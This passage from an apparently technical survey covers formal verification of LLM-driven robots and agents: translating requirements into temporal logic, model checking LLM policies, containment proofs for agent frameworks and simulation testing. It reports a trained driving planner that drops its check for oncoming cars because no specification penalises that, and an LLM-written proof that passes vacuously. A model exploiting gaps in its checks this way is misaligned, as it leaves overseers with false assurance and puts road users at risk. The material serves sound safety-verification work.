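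The results are harder to interpret for PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that includes numbers and durations. Opus 4.7's final translations passed all the automatic checks in 93.3% of cases, but only 25% matched the reference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.3% and 6.7%. This comparison is much stricter than Planetarium's, as it requires the same facts, goal and quantity to optimise, and allows only the names of objects to differ. On the Planetarium problems, it rejected 23% of Opus 4.7's final translations, all of which were equivalent to the reference. Most of the PDDL 2.1 translations could therefore still be right, but the low scores do show that passing the automatic checks is weak evidence of a correct translation, and some translations did leave out starting values or the quantity to optimise.

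Translating English into temporal logic remains harder. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) randomly generated 897 distinct linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas, described them in English and asked LLMs to translate them back. A program then checked whether each translation was logically equivalent to the original formula. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 67.7% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 62.8%. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised these scores to 69.0% and 66.8%.

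Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and more deeply nested. The largest had 80 operators and propositions, whereas G(enter → not occupied) has five, so the corridor rule should be much easier than the average. Some errors came from unclear English. The researchers inspected the sentences that no LLM could translate and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. They didn't inspect the other sentences, so they will have missed unclear ones that some LLM happened to get right.

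The same models do well on PDDL and much worse on LTL, probably because a simple PDDL problem is mostly a list of facts, while an LTL formula depends on how its parts fit together over time. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) supports this explanation with 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but had trouble combining them. In one example, its formula required an output to be set the moment the system entered a mode, which was not part of the requirement.

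Forcing an LLM to follow the grammar of LTL fixes the syntax of its formulas but doesn't ensure that they have the correct meaning, which is harder. *LTLGuard* (2026) combined such constraints with relevant examples and raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10.0% to 92.8% for the small model Mistral-7B. The share with the correct meaning rose from 7.1% to about 40%, so more than half of the well-formed formulas were still wrong.

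### Finding errors in the translation

A second LLM can compare the translation with the original text. Rosa and colleagues included such a critic among their automatic checks and inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand. Its verdict matched theirs in 13 cases. In the others, it accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones, which makes it a poor guide for repair. In one set of tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, the repair rounds reduced the share of translations that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. Newer critics may well be better, but the audit doesn't cover them.

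Another approach is to break the translation into pieces that a person can check. In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) had an LLM show which part of the formula came from which part of the sentence. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the LLM wrote G(a ∧ b), which wrongly requires *a* and *b* to be true all the time. The user can fix this by correcting only the piece for "b holds as well", so that it becomes the right-hand side of an if-then statement.

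The researchers tested this on 36 sentences that five experts had chosen to be difficult. The LLM Codex translated 16 correctly at first, and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. The researchers made the corrections themselves and had the experts' formulas to aim for, so the result shows that the pieces are easy to fix once somebody knows what is wrong, but not that an ordinary user would notice the error.

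Breaking up the sentence also helped when no person was involved. Codex could translate 11 sentences that a weaker model, Bloom, could not. When Bloom received the pieces from Codex, it translated four of the 11 sentences correctly.

Some sentences have no single correct translation. One expert wrote that whenever *a* holds, *b* must hold "in the next two steps", and meant that *b* must hold now or one step later. The LLM's formula required *b* exactly two steps later. The sentence doesn't contain enough information to settle which reading is right, so someone has to ask the writer.

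*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the user about unclear requirements before translating them into STL, the temporal logic for continuous signals. One trained detector looks for missing times, numbers or conditions, and another looks for wording with several meanings. An LLM then writes a question for the user. If the requirement is ambiguous, it works out what to ask by generating several possible formulas, translating them back into English and comparing them with the original.

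On two sets of requirements, the resulting formulas agreed with the reference formulas on 82.7% and 84.9% of sampled traces, compared with 70.3% and 73.6% for the best earlier method. Two formulas agree on a trace if it satisfies both or violates both. Agreement on sampled traces is weaker than logical equivalence. The ten people who answered the questions all had at least three years of experience with STL.

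Asking questions accounts for only part of the gain. Fang and colleagues also had five general-purpose LLMs detect problems and ask questions without the special detectors. Compared with translating directly, all five did better on one set, by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points, and worse on the other, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. These LLMs were little better than chance at recognising ambiguous requirements, so they probably asked about some that were already clear and missed some that were ambiguous.

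Even a good answer can get lost afterwards, as the main example in *ClarifySTL* shows. The requirement is that, if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, another signal x₂ must decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how far x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

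F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

The numbers in square brackets are time windows in seconds. Since the second window isn't inside the first, both count from the start of the run. The formula therefore checks x₂ during the first 30 seconds, whatever x₁ does later. If x₂ is low at the start, x₁ exceeds 0.2 at second 100 and x₂ then rises sharply, the run wrongly passes. The formula also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, whereas the user wanted it to fall by 0.5. The system made these errors even though it had asked the user two sensible questions and received clear answers to both.

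This is a reason to involve the user after the translation as well. Bayat and colleagues translate the finished formula back into English and build a controller only after the user confirms it. They use fixed grammatical rules to translate it back, since an LLM might describe what the formula was supposed to mean instead of what it means. The resulting English can be clumsy, but it follows the formula's structure.

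*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of confirmation with templates. A template is a rule with blanks, such as "A must happen before B". The LLM has to express the user's requirements by filling in the blanks, which leaves fewer ways to get the logic wrong. The system shows the rules in English for the user to correct, with sliders to set how strictly each one applies. A model checker then tests the LLM's plan against the rules and reports any violations to the user and the LLM. In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort three members of a family to another room one at a time, and two of the three possible pairs must never be left alone together.

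In a study with 12 people, participants rated the quality of the plans, the system's usability and their own satisfaction higher with these features. That is encouraging for a tool meant for people who don't know logic. But the ratings don't measure whether participants caught mistranslated rules, and a user who approved a wrong rule may still be satisfied with a plan that follows it.

Templates also limit what users can ask for. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes them and lets users write any rule in their own words. It also replaces numerical strictness settings, which had confused people, with a choice between hard and soft rules. A model checker tests the hard rules and an LLM judges the soft ones. This division is sensible because a preference such as "keep a relaxed pace" has no obvious formula. But for the hard rules, removing the templates brings back the problem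 of free translation.

Checking a formula by reading it in English can fail in the same way as writing the rule in English. "The parcel is eventually delivered and the barrier is eventually open" fairly describes the wrong formula from the hospital, and a busy nurse might well confirm it. Zhang and colleagues propose testing a translation with changed facts, for example by giving the people in their scheduling problem different free days, and comparing the solver's answer with one worked out from the English text. Dantas and colleagues suggest searching for a behaviour that satisfies only one of two candidate translations. The three-action plan is such a behaviour for the two hospital formulas. The nurse then only has to say whether it is acceptable for the robot to deliver the parcel and leave the barrier closed, without reading a formula or a paraphrase of one.

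## Checking an LLM that chooses every action

An LLM can also run a robot without writing a plan. The robot's software sends the LLM a description of the current situation, carries out the action it returns, and repeats. This leaves no plan to translate or check, but if the robot can get into only a limited number of situations, a program can query the LLM about each one in advance. The answers form the robot's policy, and a model checker can compute exactly how likely that policy is to lead to a bad outcome.

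### From answers to a Markov chain

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that does this. It needs a model of the task as a Markov decision process. The policy has three parts:

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The function *I* turns the state *s* into a prompt, *f* is the LLM, and *O* is a parser that finds an action in the LLM's reply. If *O* finds no valid action, it uses a default or reports an error. The result therefore applies to this prompt and parser as well as to the LLM.

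One of the test tasks is Frozen Lake, in which a robot has to cross a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a frisbee.

```
 0 start    1          2          3
 4          5 hole     6          7 hole
 8          9         10         11 hole
12 hole    13         14         15 frisbee
```

The robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3, and slips in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is. A run ends when the robot reaches the frisbee or falls into a hole.

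The program starts with square 0 and sends the LLM the rules and the robot's position. Suppose the LLM returns DOWN. The robot can then reach square 4, slip right to square 1, or slip left against the edge and stay at 0. The program records these three moves and queries the LLM for squares 4 and 1. It queries each square once and skips any square that the policy can't reach. When it finds no new squares, it has one action for every reachable state. The decision process is then a Markov chain, because the only uncertainty left is whether the robot slips on the ice.

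Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability x(s) of eventually falling into the water from each square *s*. x(s) is 1 in a hole and 0 at the frisbee. Everywhere else, it is the average of the values of x after the three possible slips, and Storm solves the resulting set of equations.

### Five small models on three tasks

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models that run on an ordinary computer. In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader must not go bankrupt. They compared the models with policies trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. The table shows the probability of failure.

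| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Robot falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, a robot that picked every move at random would fall in with probability 0.986, so four of the LLMs did little or no better than chance. The best possible policy reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17, or about 0.82, and otherwise falls in. The trained policy matches this, falling in with probability 0.18. These LLMs are tiny by current standards, and Gross and colleagues did not try to find good prompts, so the results illustrate the method more than they measure what LLMs can do.

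Mistral seems to have beaten the best possible policy. Its Markov chain had only 4 states and 10 transitions, which is what the rules of the ice would produce if the LLM answered UP in every square.

| Square | Moves up | Slips left | Slips right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays at 0 | stays at 0 | 1 |
| 1 | stays at 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | stays at 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | stays at 3 | 2 | stays at 3 |

Mistral's robot slides back and forth along the top row forever, so it never falls in and never reaches the frisbee. Counting each destination once per square gives 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 transitions between four states, which is what the tool reported. No other policy gives a probability of exactly 0 of falling in. Any other action in square 0 can take the robot to square 4. From there, even if it makes only moves with no immediate risk of a fall, it can slide through squares 8, 9 and 10 to square 6, which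 has a hole on either side.

As with the corridor rule, the safety property needs a goal property beside it, such as P≥0.8(F *frisbee*). The trained policy would probably pass, and Mistral would score 0. Gross and colleagues report only the safety probabilities, so it is also unclear whether the safe policies in their other tasks achieve their goals. The taxi prompt mentions neither passengers nor the actions for picking them up, so a taxi that never runs out of fuel may not be carrying anybody. Similarly, a trader can avoid bankruptcy by never buying anything.

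The taxi results also show why the parser matters. DeepSeek's chain had six states, and two of its answers contained no valid action, so its perfect score may be partly due to the parser's default.

### What the exact probability depends on

The method requires fixed random seeds, a policy without memory, a known model of the environment and perfect observation of the state.

An LLM normally picks each token at random from a list of probabilities. Gross and colleagues fixed the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. Without a fixed seed, one recorded answer per state can hide a rare mistake. Suppose the hospital robot has closed its barrier and asks the LLM at every look whether to enter the corridor. While somebody is still in there, the LLM wrongly answers "go" once in a thousand times. After each "wait",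 the corridor clears with probability 0.1. The probability *x* that the robot enters an occupied corridor then satisfies

x = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.9 × x,

so *x* is about 0.0099. A mistake with a chance of one in a thousand per answer becomes one in a hundred per delivery. The tool would most likely have recorded "wait" for this state and reported 0.

In principle, a model checker can handle an LLM whose answers are random. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains that a policy that chooses at random still gives a Markov chain, whose probabilities combine those of the policy and the environment. But the checker needs the probability of each action, and Ollama, the program that ran the LLMs, did not provide the token probabilities needed to calculate it.

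When those probabilities are available, the difficulty is the number of possible texts. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) treat every text that an LLM might write as a state. In one test, their tool kept the most likely tokens at each step until their probabilities added up to 80% or it had 15 tokens, and put the rest into a single dead-end state. Generating five tokens with Mistral-7B still produced about 255,000 states. Dropping 20% of the probability at each of five steps would leave out about two-thirds of the total, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, so the result is exact only for the reduced model. The name of an action is just a few tokens long, so checking it would take much less computation than checking the hundreds of tokens that an LLM may write when it reasons before answering.

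Fixing the seed may not be enough either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that rounding in the arithmetic can make outputs differ between runs even when the LLM always takes the most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change how the numbers are added up. A robot that uses a shared server could therefore get a different answer from the one in the verified chain because other customers' requests changed the batch size. Engineers can prevent this, but the server may get less done. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test in which an LLM gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but the server handled about 61.5% less work.

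An engineer can also avoid the problem by having the LLM write a complete policy once, because the finished policy gives the same action however the server behaves. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) takes this approach and uses Storm to compare the probability that the LLM's policies achieve with the best that any policy can achieve.

The second condition, no memory, rules out most LLM agents in use because their prompts include what has happened so far. Two robots on the same square may then act differently because they took different routes, so the checker has to treat each history as a separate state. Frozen Lake has 16 squares, but ten moves with three outcomes each allow up to 59,049 histories. No algorithm can decide every requirement for neural agents with memory on runs of unlimited length. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural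 Agents* (2025) therefore uses bounded model checking and searches for loops and for conditions that stay true throughout a run. A simpler solution is to replace the history in the prompt with a short, fixed list of facts, such as whether the barrier is closed, and include those facts in the state. This makes the policy memoryless, but the LLM may lack information it needs.

An error in the environment model can completely change the answer. In the Frozen Lake model, the ice never carries the robot backwards. If it did so even once in a thousand moves, the robot that always answers UP would stay on the ice until it eventually slipped down from the top row, and its probability of drowning would rise from 0 to nearly 1. For many software agents, no environment model exists. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes a system that learns a Markov decision process from an agent's observed behaviour and checks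 it during operation. The resulting probabilities are estimates, and the learned model can't account for situations that the agent has never met.

Finally, the prompt contains the robot's true position. A robot that relies on a camera may misidentify its square, and the LLM may then choose an action that suits the wrong square, so the formal model would also have to include the camera's errors.

### Allowing the LLM any answer

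A second approach makes no assumptions about the LLM. Whenever the system consults the LLM, the model of the system includes a move for every answer the LLM could give, and the checker looks for any sequence of answers that breaks the rule. The program around the LLM therefore has to prevent harm whatever the LLM returns.

For the hospital robot, this program could pass "go" to the motors only if the barrier is closed and the corridor is clear. The corridor rule then holds with any LLM, even one that is badly trained or that somebody is trying to manipulate. Seeds and memory no longer affect the result, because the model includes every possible sequence of answers. The result still holds after the LLM is updated, whereas the exact method would have to be run again. The result does depend on the model of the corridor and on the sensors.

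But the guarantee can't include delivery, because an LLM could always answer "wait", and then F *delivered* fails. No filter on bad actions can fix that. The engineer has to either add an assumption about the LLM or have the program take over after a while.

The approach can also reject useful systems. Without the filter, the checker returns a counterexample in which the LLM answers "go" while somebody is in the corridor, even if the real LLM would never do so. On Frozen Lake, a filter that rules out falling in would have to force UP in every square, because every other policy risks falling in. It would therefore block the policy that reaches the frisbee 82% of the time. Requiring safety for every LLM works well only where the program can block the harmful actions and still leave a way to finish the task.

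Fang (2026), in *AgentVerify*, applies the idea to software agents. The LLM is a component that may choose anything within a state machine, which covers the agent's memory, its tools and its requests for human approval. The framework includes 23 LTL templates, such as a rule that an agent must never delete something and later send an email:

¬F(delete ∧ F email).

In one test scenario, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary to a manager. According to Fang, the violation is that the agent does both without human approval in between. This is another well-formed formula that doesn't match its description, because it doesn't mention approval. Any agent that does what the user asked must violate it, even if somebody approved.

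Fang recorded an agent's runs in 15 scenarios and checked the recordings, with a reported accuracy of 86.67%. Because the recordings don't cover what else the LLM might have done, this result doesn't test the idea that the LLM may answer anything. Simple checks before and after each action, without temporal logic, scored 80%, a difference equivalent to one scenario. A variant that proved each component correct under assumptions about the others scored 26.67%. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

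*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) comes closer to the full guarantee. It verifies PocketFlow, a small framework for building LLM agents, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof models the LLM as a procedure with no content that may return any of four kinds of action. It shows that whatever the LLM returns, the framework reads files only inside a permitted folder, calls only permitted tools and stops after a set number of steps. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also treats the LLM as an adversary limited only by the actions that the surrounding program accepts.

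The proof by Moon and Varshney covers harm only if every effect on the outside world passes through the verified framework. It is strongest when the list of actions is short and specific. If "run any command" is on the list, confirming that the agent used a permitted action means very little. The method also can't establish that an answer is truthful, because that depends on what the text means. One of Fang's templates forbids deceptive replies, but the state machine can apply it only if something else has already identified which replies are deceptive.

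Moon and Varshney used LLMs to write the specifications and proofs. In one version, the LLM never filled in a field that should have recorded some of the agent's actions. A rule that every recorded action must be permitted is true when there are no records, so the proof succeeded without checking those actions. The three automatic tests that Moon and Varshney had added to catch weak specifications missed this familiar problem.

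An engineer could combine the two approaches by requiring the corridor rule to hold for any LLM, then computing the probability of delivery for the particular LLM in the robot. That probability is reliable only if all the conditions of the exact method are met, but an error in it would risk late parcels rather than injuries to nurses.

### Testing an LLM's explanations

People also use LLMs to explain the decisions of other policies, such as a trained neural network that can't give reasons. An explanation might be that the robot avoided going right because it could never have reached the goal from there. This is a claim about the environment, and a model checker can test it.

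In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used Storm to compute two values. V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from state *s*, and Q(s, a) is the highest probability after first taking action *a*. A state with V(s) = 0 is a dead end, and the best actions are those with the highest Q. They asked LLMs to name the best and worst actions, find dead ends, say which of two states was safer and answer similar questions, then compared the answers with Storm's results. They chose the questions that seemed hardest, such as those where only one of several actions was right.

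Across seven small environments, Qwen3.5 averaged 0.85, Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and the tiny Gemma 3 1B 0.43, while random answers averaged 0.51. Scores varied widely between environments. Qwen3.5 got almost everything right in the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, which is common online, but scored 0.59 on a scheduling task where random answers scored 0.53. In several environments, every score for comparing two states is either 0 or 1. Those scores probably come from very few questions, yet they count as much as the others.

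On Frozen Lake, both larger models almost always recognised whether all successful runs must cross a given square. But they named a best action in only 55% of the hard cases, compared with 27% for random answers. Even for models much newer than those in the 2025 experiment, identifying features of the map correctly still doesn't guarantee choosing a best action.

The questions test facts that an explanation would need, but not an explanation itself. An LLM could answer them all correctly and still give a reason unrelated to the policy's choice. Gross and Spieker also warn that an LLM that names the best actions may not reach the goal when it acts as the policy itself. The robot that always answers UP is an example. Moving up in the top row doesn't lower its chance of success, because it can still cross the ice later with the same 14/17 chance. UP is therefore a best action in all four squares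 by this definition, so the robot would pass the test in every square it visits but never reach the frisbee.

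## Running plans in simulation

The Frozen Lake model reduced a robot's movement to a jump from one square to the next, and the corridor model reduced it to a change between "waiting" and "entering". Neither model includes speed, weight or a camera. A simulator simulates these in small time steps, so it can show a robot that follows a sound plan but brakes too late. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) describes a simulator that updates the physics of a cheap robot arm 240 times a second. The arm's controller receives two camera images and the joint positions and chooses a movement 30 times a second, so each choice covers eight physics steps.

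### From a plan to a verdict on a trace

A simulator can't directly run a plan step such as "go through the corridor". A controller has to turn each step into wheel speeds or joint movements, so the simulation tests the plan and controller together. Hickok had the LLM GPT-6.1 Sol operate the simulated arm in 60 test episodes. It succeeded in 35% of them when it commanded the arm directly, in 67% when it wrote code to control the arm, and in 85% when that code also used a trained neural network for grasping.

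The simulator runs the controller from chosen starting conditions and records positions, speeds and contacts at every time step. A small program then labels each step with the propositions that are true in it, using a threshold for every word in the specification. In Hickok's tests, the arm counts as touching an object if it presses with more than 0.05 newtons, and one object is "next to" another if their outlines are within two inches. A stricter threshold of one inch could give a lower success rate for the same runs.

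Finally, a checker evaluates the formula on the labelled trace. This is much easier than model checking because there is only one path to check. But a simulated run has to end, and if the parcel hasn't arrived by then, F *delivered* might have come true later. The usual solution is to add a deadline, such as F[0,120] *delivered* in STL, which requires delivery within 120 seconds.

Without deadlines, some clearly unsafe behavior can also satisfy a rule. One traffic rule in Yang and colleagues' 2023 driving experiments, G(pedestrian → F stop), requires a car to stop eventually whenever there is a pedestrian. It sets no time limit, so a car that hits a pedestrian and stops only at the end of its journey satisfies it.

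### STL robustness

Suppose the hospital robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from any person. With *d* for the distance in metres, the rule is G(d > 0.5). Its STL robustness is the smallest margin during the run:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 0.5)

As before, a positive margin means a pass and a negative one a violation. At exactly zero, the sign doesn't settle the matter.

Say the robot is moving at 1 metre per second when a porter steps out 1.6 metres ahead and stands still. The robot needs 0.5 seconds to react, then slows by 1 metre per second every second.

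| Time | Distance to the porter | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.60 m | 1.10 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.10 m | 0.60 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.725 m | 0.225 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.60 m | 0.10 m |

The robot has now stopped, so ρ is 0.10 metres and the run passes. If the robot takes 0.7 seconds to react, it travels another 0.2 metres before braking and stops 0.4 metres from the porter, so ρ is −0.10 metres. Neither run ends in a collision, so a tester who counted only collisions would see no difference.

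The margin can also show whether the recording is detailed enough. If the robot and a person can approach each other at up to 2 metres per second, and the simulator records their distance every 0.5 seconds, the distance could fall up to 0.5 metres below the lowest recorded value between recordings. A margin of 0.10 metres is then too small to confirm a pass. If the simulator records every 0.05 seconds, the distance can fall at most 0.05 metres below the lowest recorded value, so the same margin is enough to confirm the pass.

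F takes the largest margin over time instead of the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. Suppose the robot must also get within 0.3 metres of the ward in two minutes. A robot that stays 12 metres from the ward may keep a comfortable distance from everybody, but its margin for delivery is 0.3 − 12 = −11.7. Its margin for the combined rule is also −11.7, because "and" takes the smaller margin.

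### Verdicts as feedback for the planner

Yang and colleagues used such verdicts to train an LLM. They asked the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for the steps of a driving task, then asked it to restate them using a fixed list of propositions and actions. A parser turned the restated steps into an automaton with one state per step.

They proposed two ways of scoring the automaton. If an abstract model of the traffic exists, NuSMV counts how many specifications the automaton satisfies in that model. Otherwise, the automaton drives in a simulator several times, and its score for each specification is the share of traces that satisfy that specification. Of any two plans for the same task, the one that satisfies more specifications is preferred. Ten plans for one task give 45 pairs. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the LLM to make it more likely to write the preferred plan of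 each pair.

In the experiment, the model checker ranked the plans. Training on about 3,000 pairs raised the share of specifications satisfied from 60% to over 90%, and the share also rose on driving tasks that were not in the training data. Scores in the driving simulator, Carla, rose too, and Yang and colleagues conclude that simulation can replace the model checker when no abstract model is available. The results make this plausible, but they show only that both scores rose. Training depends on which of two plans scores higher, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether the simulator and the model checker rank plans the same way.

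Carla also supplied the propositions' truth values, so these runs tested the plans with motion and timing but with little chance of a missed pedestrian. The evidence for real roads came from the object-detector comparison described earlier, not from driving a real car.

Before training, Llama 2's plan for turning left was to wait for the green left-turn light and then for oncoming traffic to clear, which failed one of the 15 specifications. After training, its plan turns as soon as the left-turn light is green, without checking for oncoming cars, and passes all 15. None of the specifications requires that check when the left-turn light is green, so training did not penalise dropping it. A simulation in which some drivers run red lights could have revealed the danger if a specification penalised near misses.

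Llama 2 is long out of date, and later work from the same group does not change the LLM's parameters. *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of violated specifications to a second LLM, which rewrites the prompt. With GPT-4o as the planner, the plans satisfied 86% of the specifications on test tasks, compared with 98% for the older training method. The newer method did better on other robots. Prompts written for an outdoor robot scored 88% on an indoor robot and 85% on a robot arm, while the older method fell from 90% to 63% and 75%, respectively. These percentages come from the model checker, with 20 tasks per robot. The group also ran plans on the real robots, but only as demonstrations, which do not provide a failure rate.

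*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks the simulated execution itself. An LLM may choose different actions each time it gets the same task, so SENTINEL runs each task five times and merges the traces into a tree that branches where the runs diverge. It checks this tree using computation tree logic (CTL), in which AG means "always, on every branch". The branches cover only those five runs, and Zhan and colleagues state that the method detects violations but does not guarantee their absence.

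GPT-5.5's written plans were safe in 89.9% of cases, compared with 67.3% for its simulated runs. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 91.9% and 55.0%. The plans and the runs came from different simulators and partly different tasks, so problems in execution may not explain the whole drop. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to details missing from the plans, such as the exact coordinates where the robot should place an object.

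Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the runs. It recognised 95% of the safe ones but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by objecting to the wrong part. When an agent revised its behaviour using the checker's counterexamples, the share of safe runs rose by 10.8%, compared with 5.2% when it used the judge's comments. This comparison favours the checker somewhat, because its feedback came from the same formulas used to classify runs as safe.

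### Searching for failures

Repeating the same few runs rarely reveals a new problem. Falsification is a search for starting conditions that make a system violate its specification. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used the tools Scenic and VerifAI for this search in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

Scenic is a programming language for describing many similar situations at once. Its programs look like ordinary code, except that a value can be a range. In the team's program, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, and the line `with startDelay (7, 15)` makes the pedestrian start at a random time 7 to 15 seconds into the run. The pedestrian then walks 4 to 7 metres and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. Scenic also works with other simulators, including X-Plane for aircraft, according to *David vs. Goliath* (2025).

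VerifAI picks values from these ranges, runs the simulation, calculates the robustness and stores the result. It can pick at random or use earlier results to choose the next values, and for the second method the margin is more useful than a yes or no. In the porter example, reaction times of 0.3 and 0.5 seconds give margins of 0.30 and 0.10 metres. Both runs pass, but the margin shrinks as the reaction slows, so the search tries an even slower reaction next.

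The team's main specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. About 2% of 1,294 simulations with randomly drawn values violated it. At that rate, ten random tests would have had about an 82% chance of finding no violations. The failures also followed no simple pattern that someone could have guessed from a few hand-picked tests. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) mentions that researchers have also used VerifAI to find faults in an aircraft taxiing system and to retrain it.

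### Scenarios written by LLMs

Writing Scenic programs takes skill, but an LLM can produce hundreds of them from traffic rules or accident reports. Many of these programs don't run, and some that do run describe the wrong situation.

In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 123 descriptions from driving regulations, crash statistics and other sources. For each description, an LLM writes a program in parts, first the road, then the tested car, then the other road users. For each part, the LLM is given the code so far and similar examples. With Gemini 3 Flash, 76.4% of the programs ran in the simulator, but none did without the examples and instructions.

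A human evaluator then compared the running scenarios with their descriptions and found an average match of 76.1%. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall score of 58.2%, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier methods. The match was 91% for roads and 96% for weather and lighting, but only 58% for objects and road users. Errors matter most there, because a test of braking for a cyclist needs the cyclist to behave as described.

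Whether a generated scenario runs depends heavily on the LLM. In *Text2Scenario* (2025), 87% of ChatGPT-4.0's scenarios ran, compared with 5% and 20% for two weaker models. Human experts got nearly all of theirs to run because they could test and correct them. Newer LLMs can do the same if they have access to the simulator, so scenarios that fail to run should become less of a problem. Making a scenario match the intended situation is harder, because the simulator gives no error message when, for example, a cyclist turns the wrong way.

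Even a scenario that matches its description can be a bad test. At 1 metre per second, the robot from the porter example needs 1 metre to react and stop, so it can't keep its required distance from someone who steps out less than 1.5 metres ahead. An LLM prompted to produce a violation can do so by placing a person 1 metre away. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses LLMs to look for collisions in Carla, therefore labels each collision according to whether the car could have avoided it. The label depends on the moment from which avoidability is judged. The robot can't avoid a violation once the porter appears, but it could have approached the doorway more slowly.

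*Teach-to-Crash* also discards scenarios that fail its validity check. It doesn't give the LLMs feedback on which scenarios failed or why, so they may repeat the same mistakes.

Starting from real accidents avoids some of this, because the situation is at least possible. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that turns crash reports into Scenic programs and generates 2,000 random variants of each. Two people compared the reconstructions with the reports, and nearly 90% of their ratings for T-junctions were "match" or "mostly match".

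In their agenda on embodied AI, Zheng and colleagues recommend giving the scenario generator explicit rules about physics and how objects can relate to each other. They also want testers to measure which kinds of objects, movements and conditions the scenarios cover instead of just counting scenarios. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) describes a research meeting whose participants saw LLMs as useful for writing tests but would not trust them to decide whether a system passed. That seems right, at least as long as a temporal-logic checker can make the decision.

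### How many runs are enough

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent simulated runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would still fail once every 20 days on average.

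The same arithmetic applies to successes. In *DuoBench* (2026), two-armed robots attempted one task 15 times in the real world and never succeeded. The 95% interval for their success rate still goes up to 20%.

If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630. An engineer who fixes the fault can't just drop the failed run and keep the other 2,999, because those runs tested the old software. The runs must also be independent. Three thousand runs that differ only in the colour of the porter's shirt provide little more evidence than one run. The formula also doesn't apply to a guided search, which chooses each run based on the previous ones.

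The bound applies only to the distribution of situations the simulator draws from. In the team's Scenic program, every starting delay between 7 and 15 seconds was equally likely. The 2% failure rate is an estimate for pedestrians who behave this way, and real pedestrians may hesitate at dangerous moments much more or less often.

The simulator may leave out some situations altogether. Suppose someone ducks under the barrier in 1% of real deliveries but never in the simulator, which is otherwise perfect. After 3,000 clean runs, the real failure rate could still be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%. A million more clean runs would shrink the first term but not the second.

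Real driving avoids this gap, but it takes too long. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that an automated system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and a software update can require new evidence.

### How far simulated results carry over

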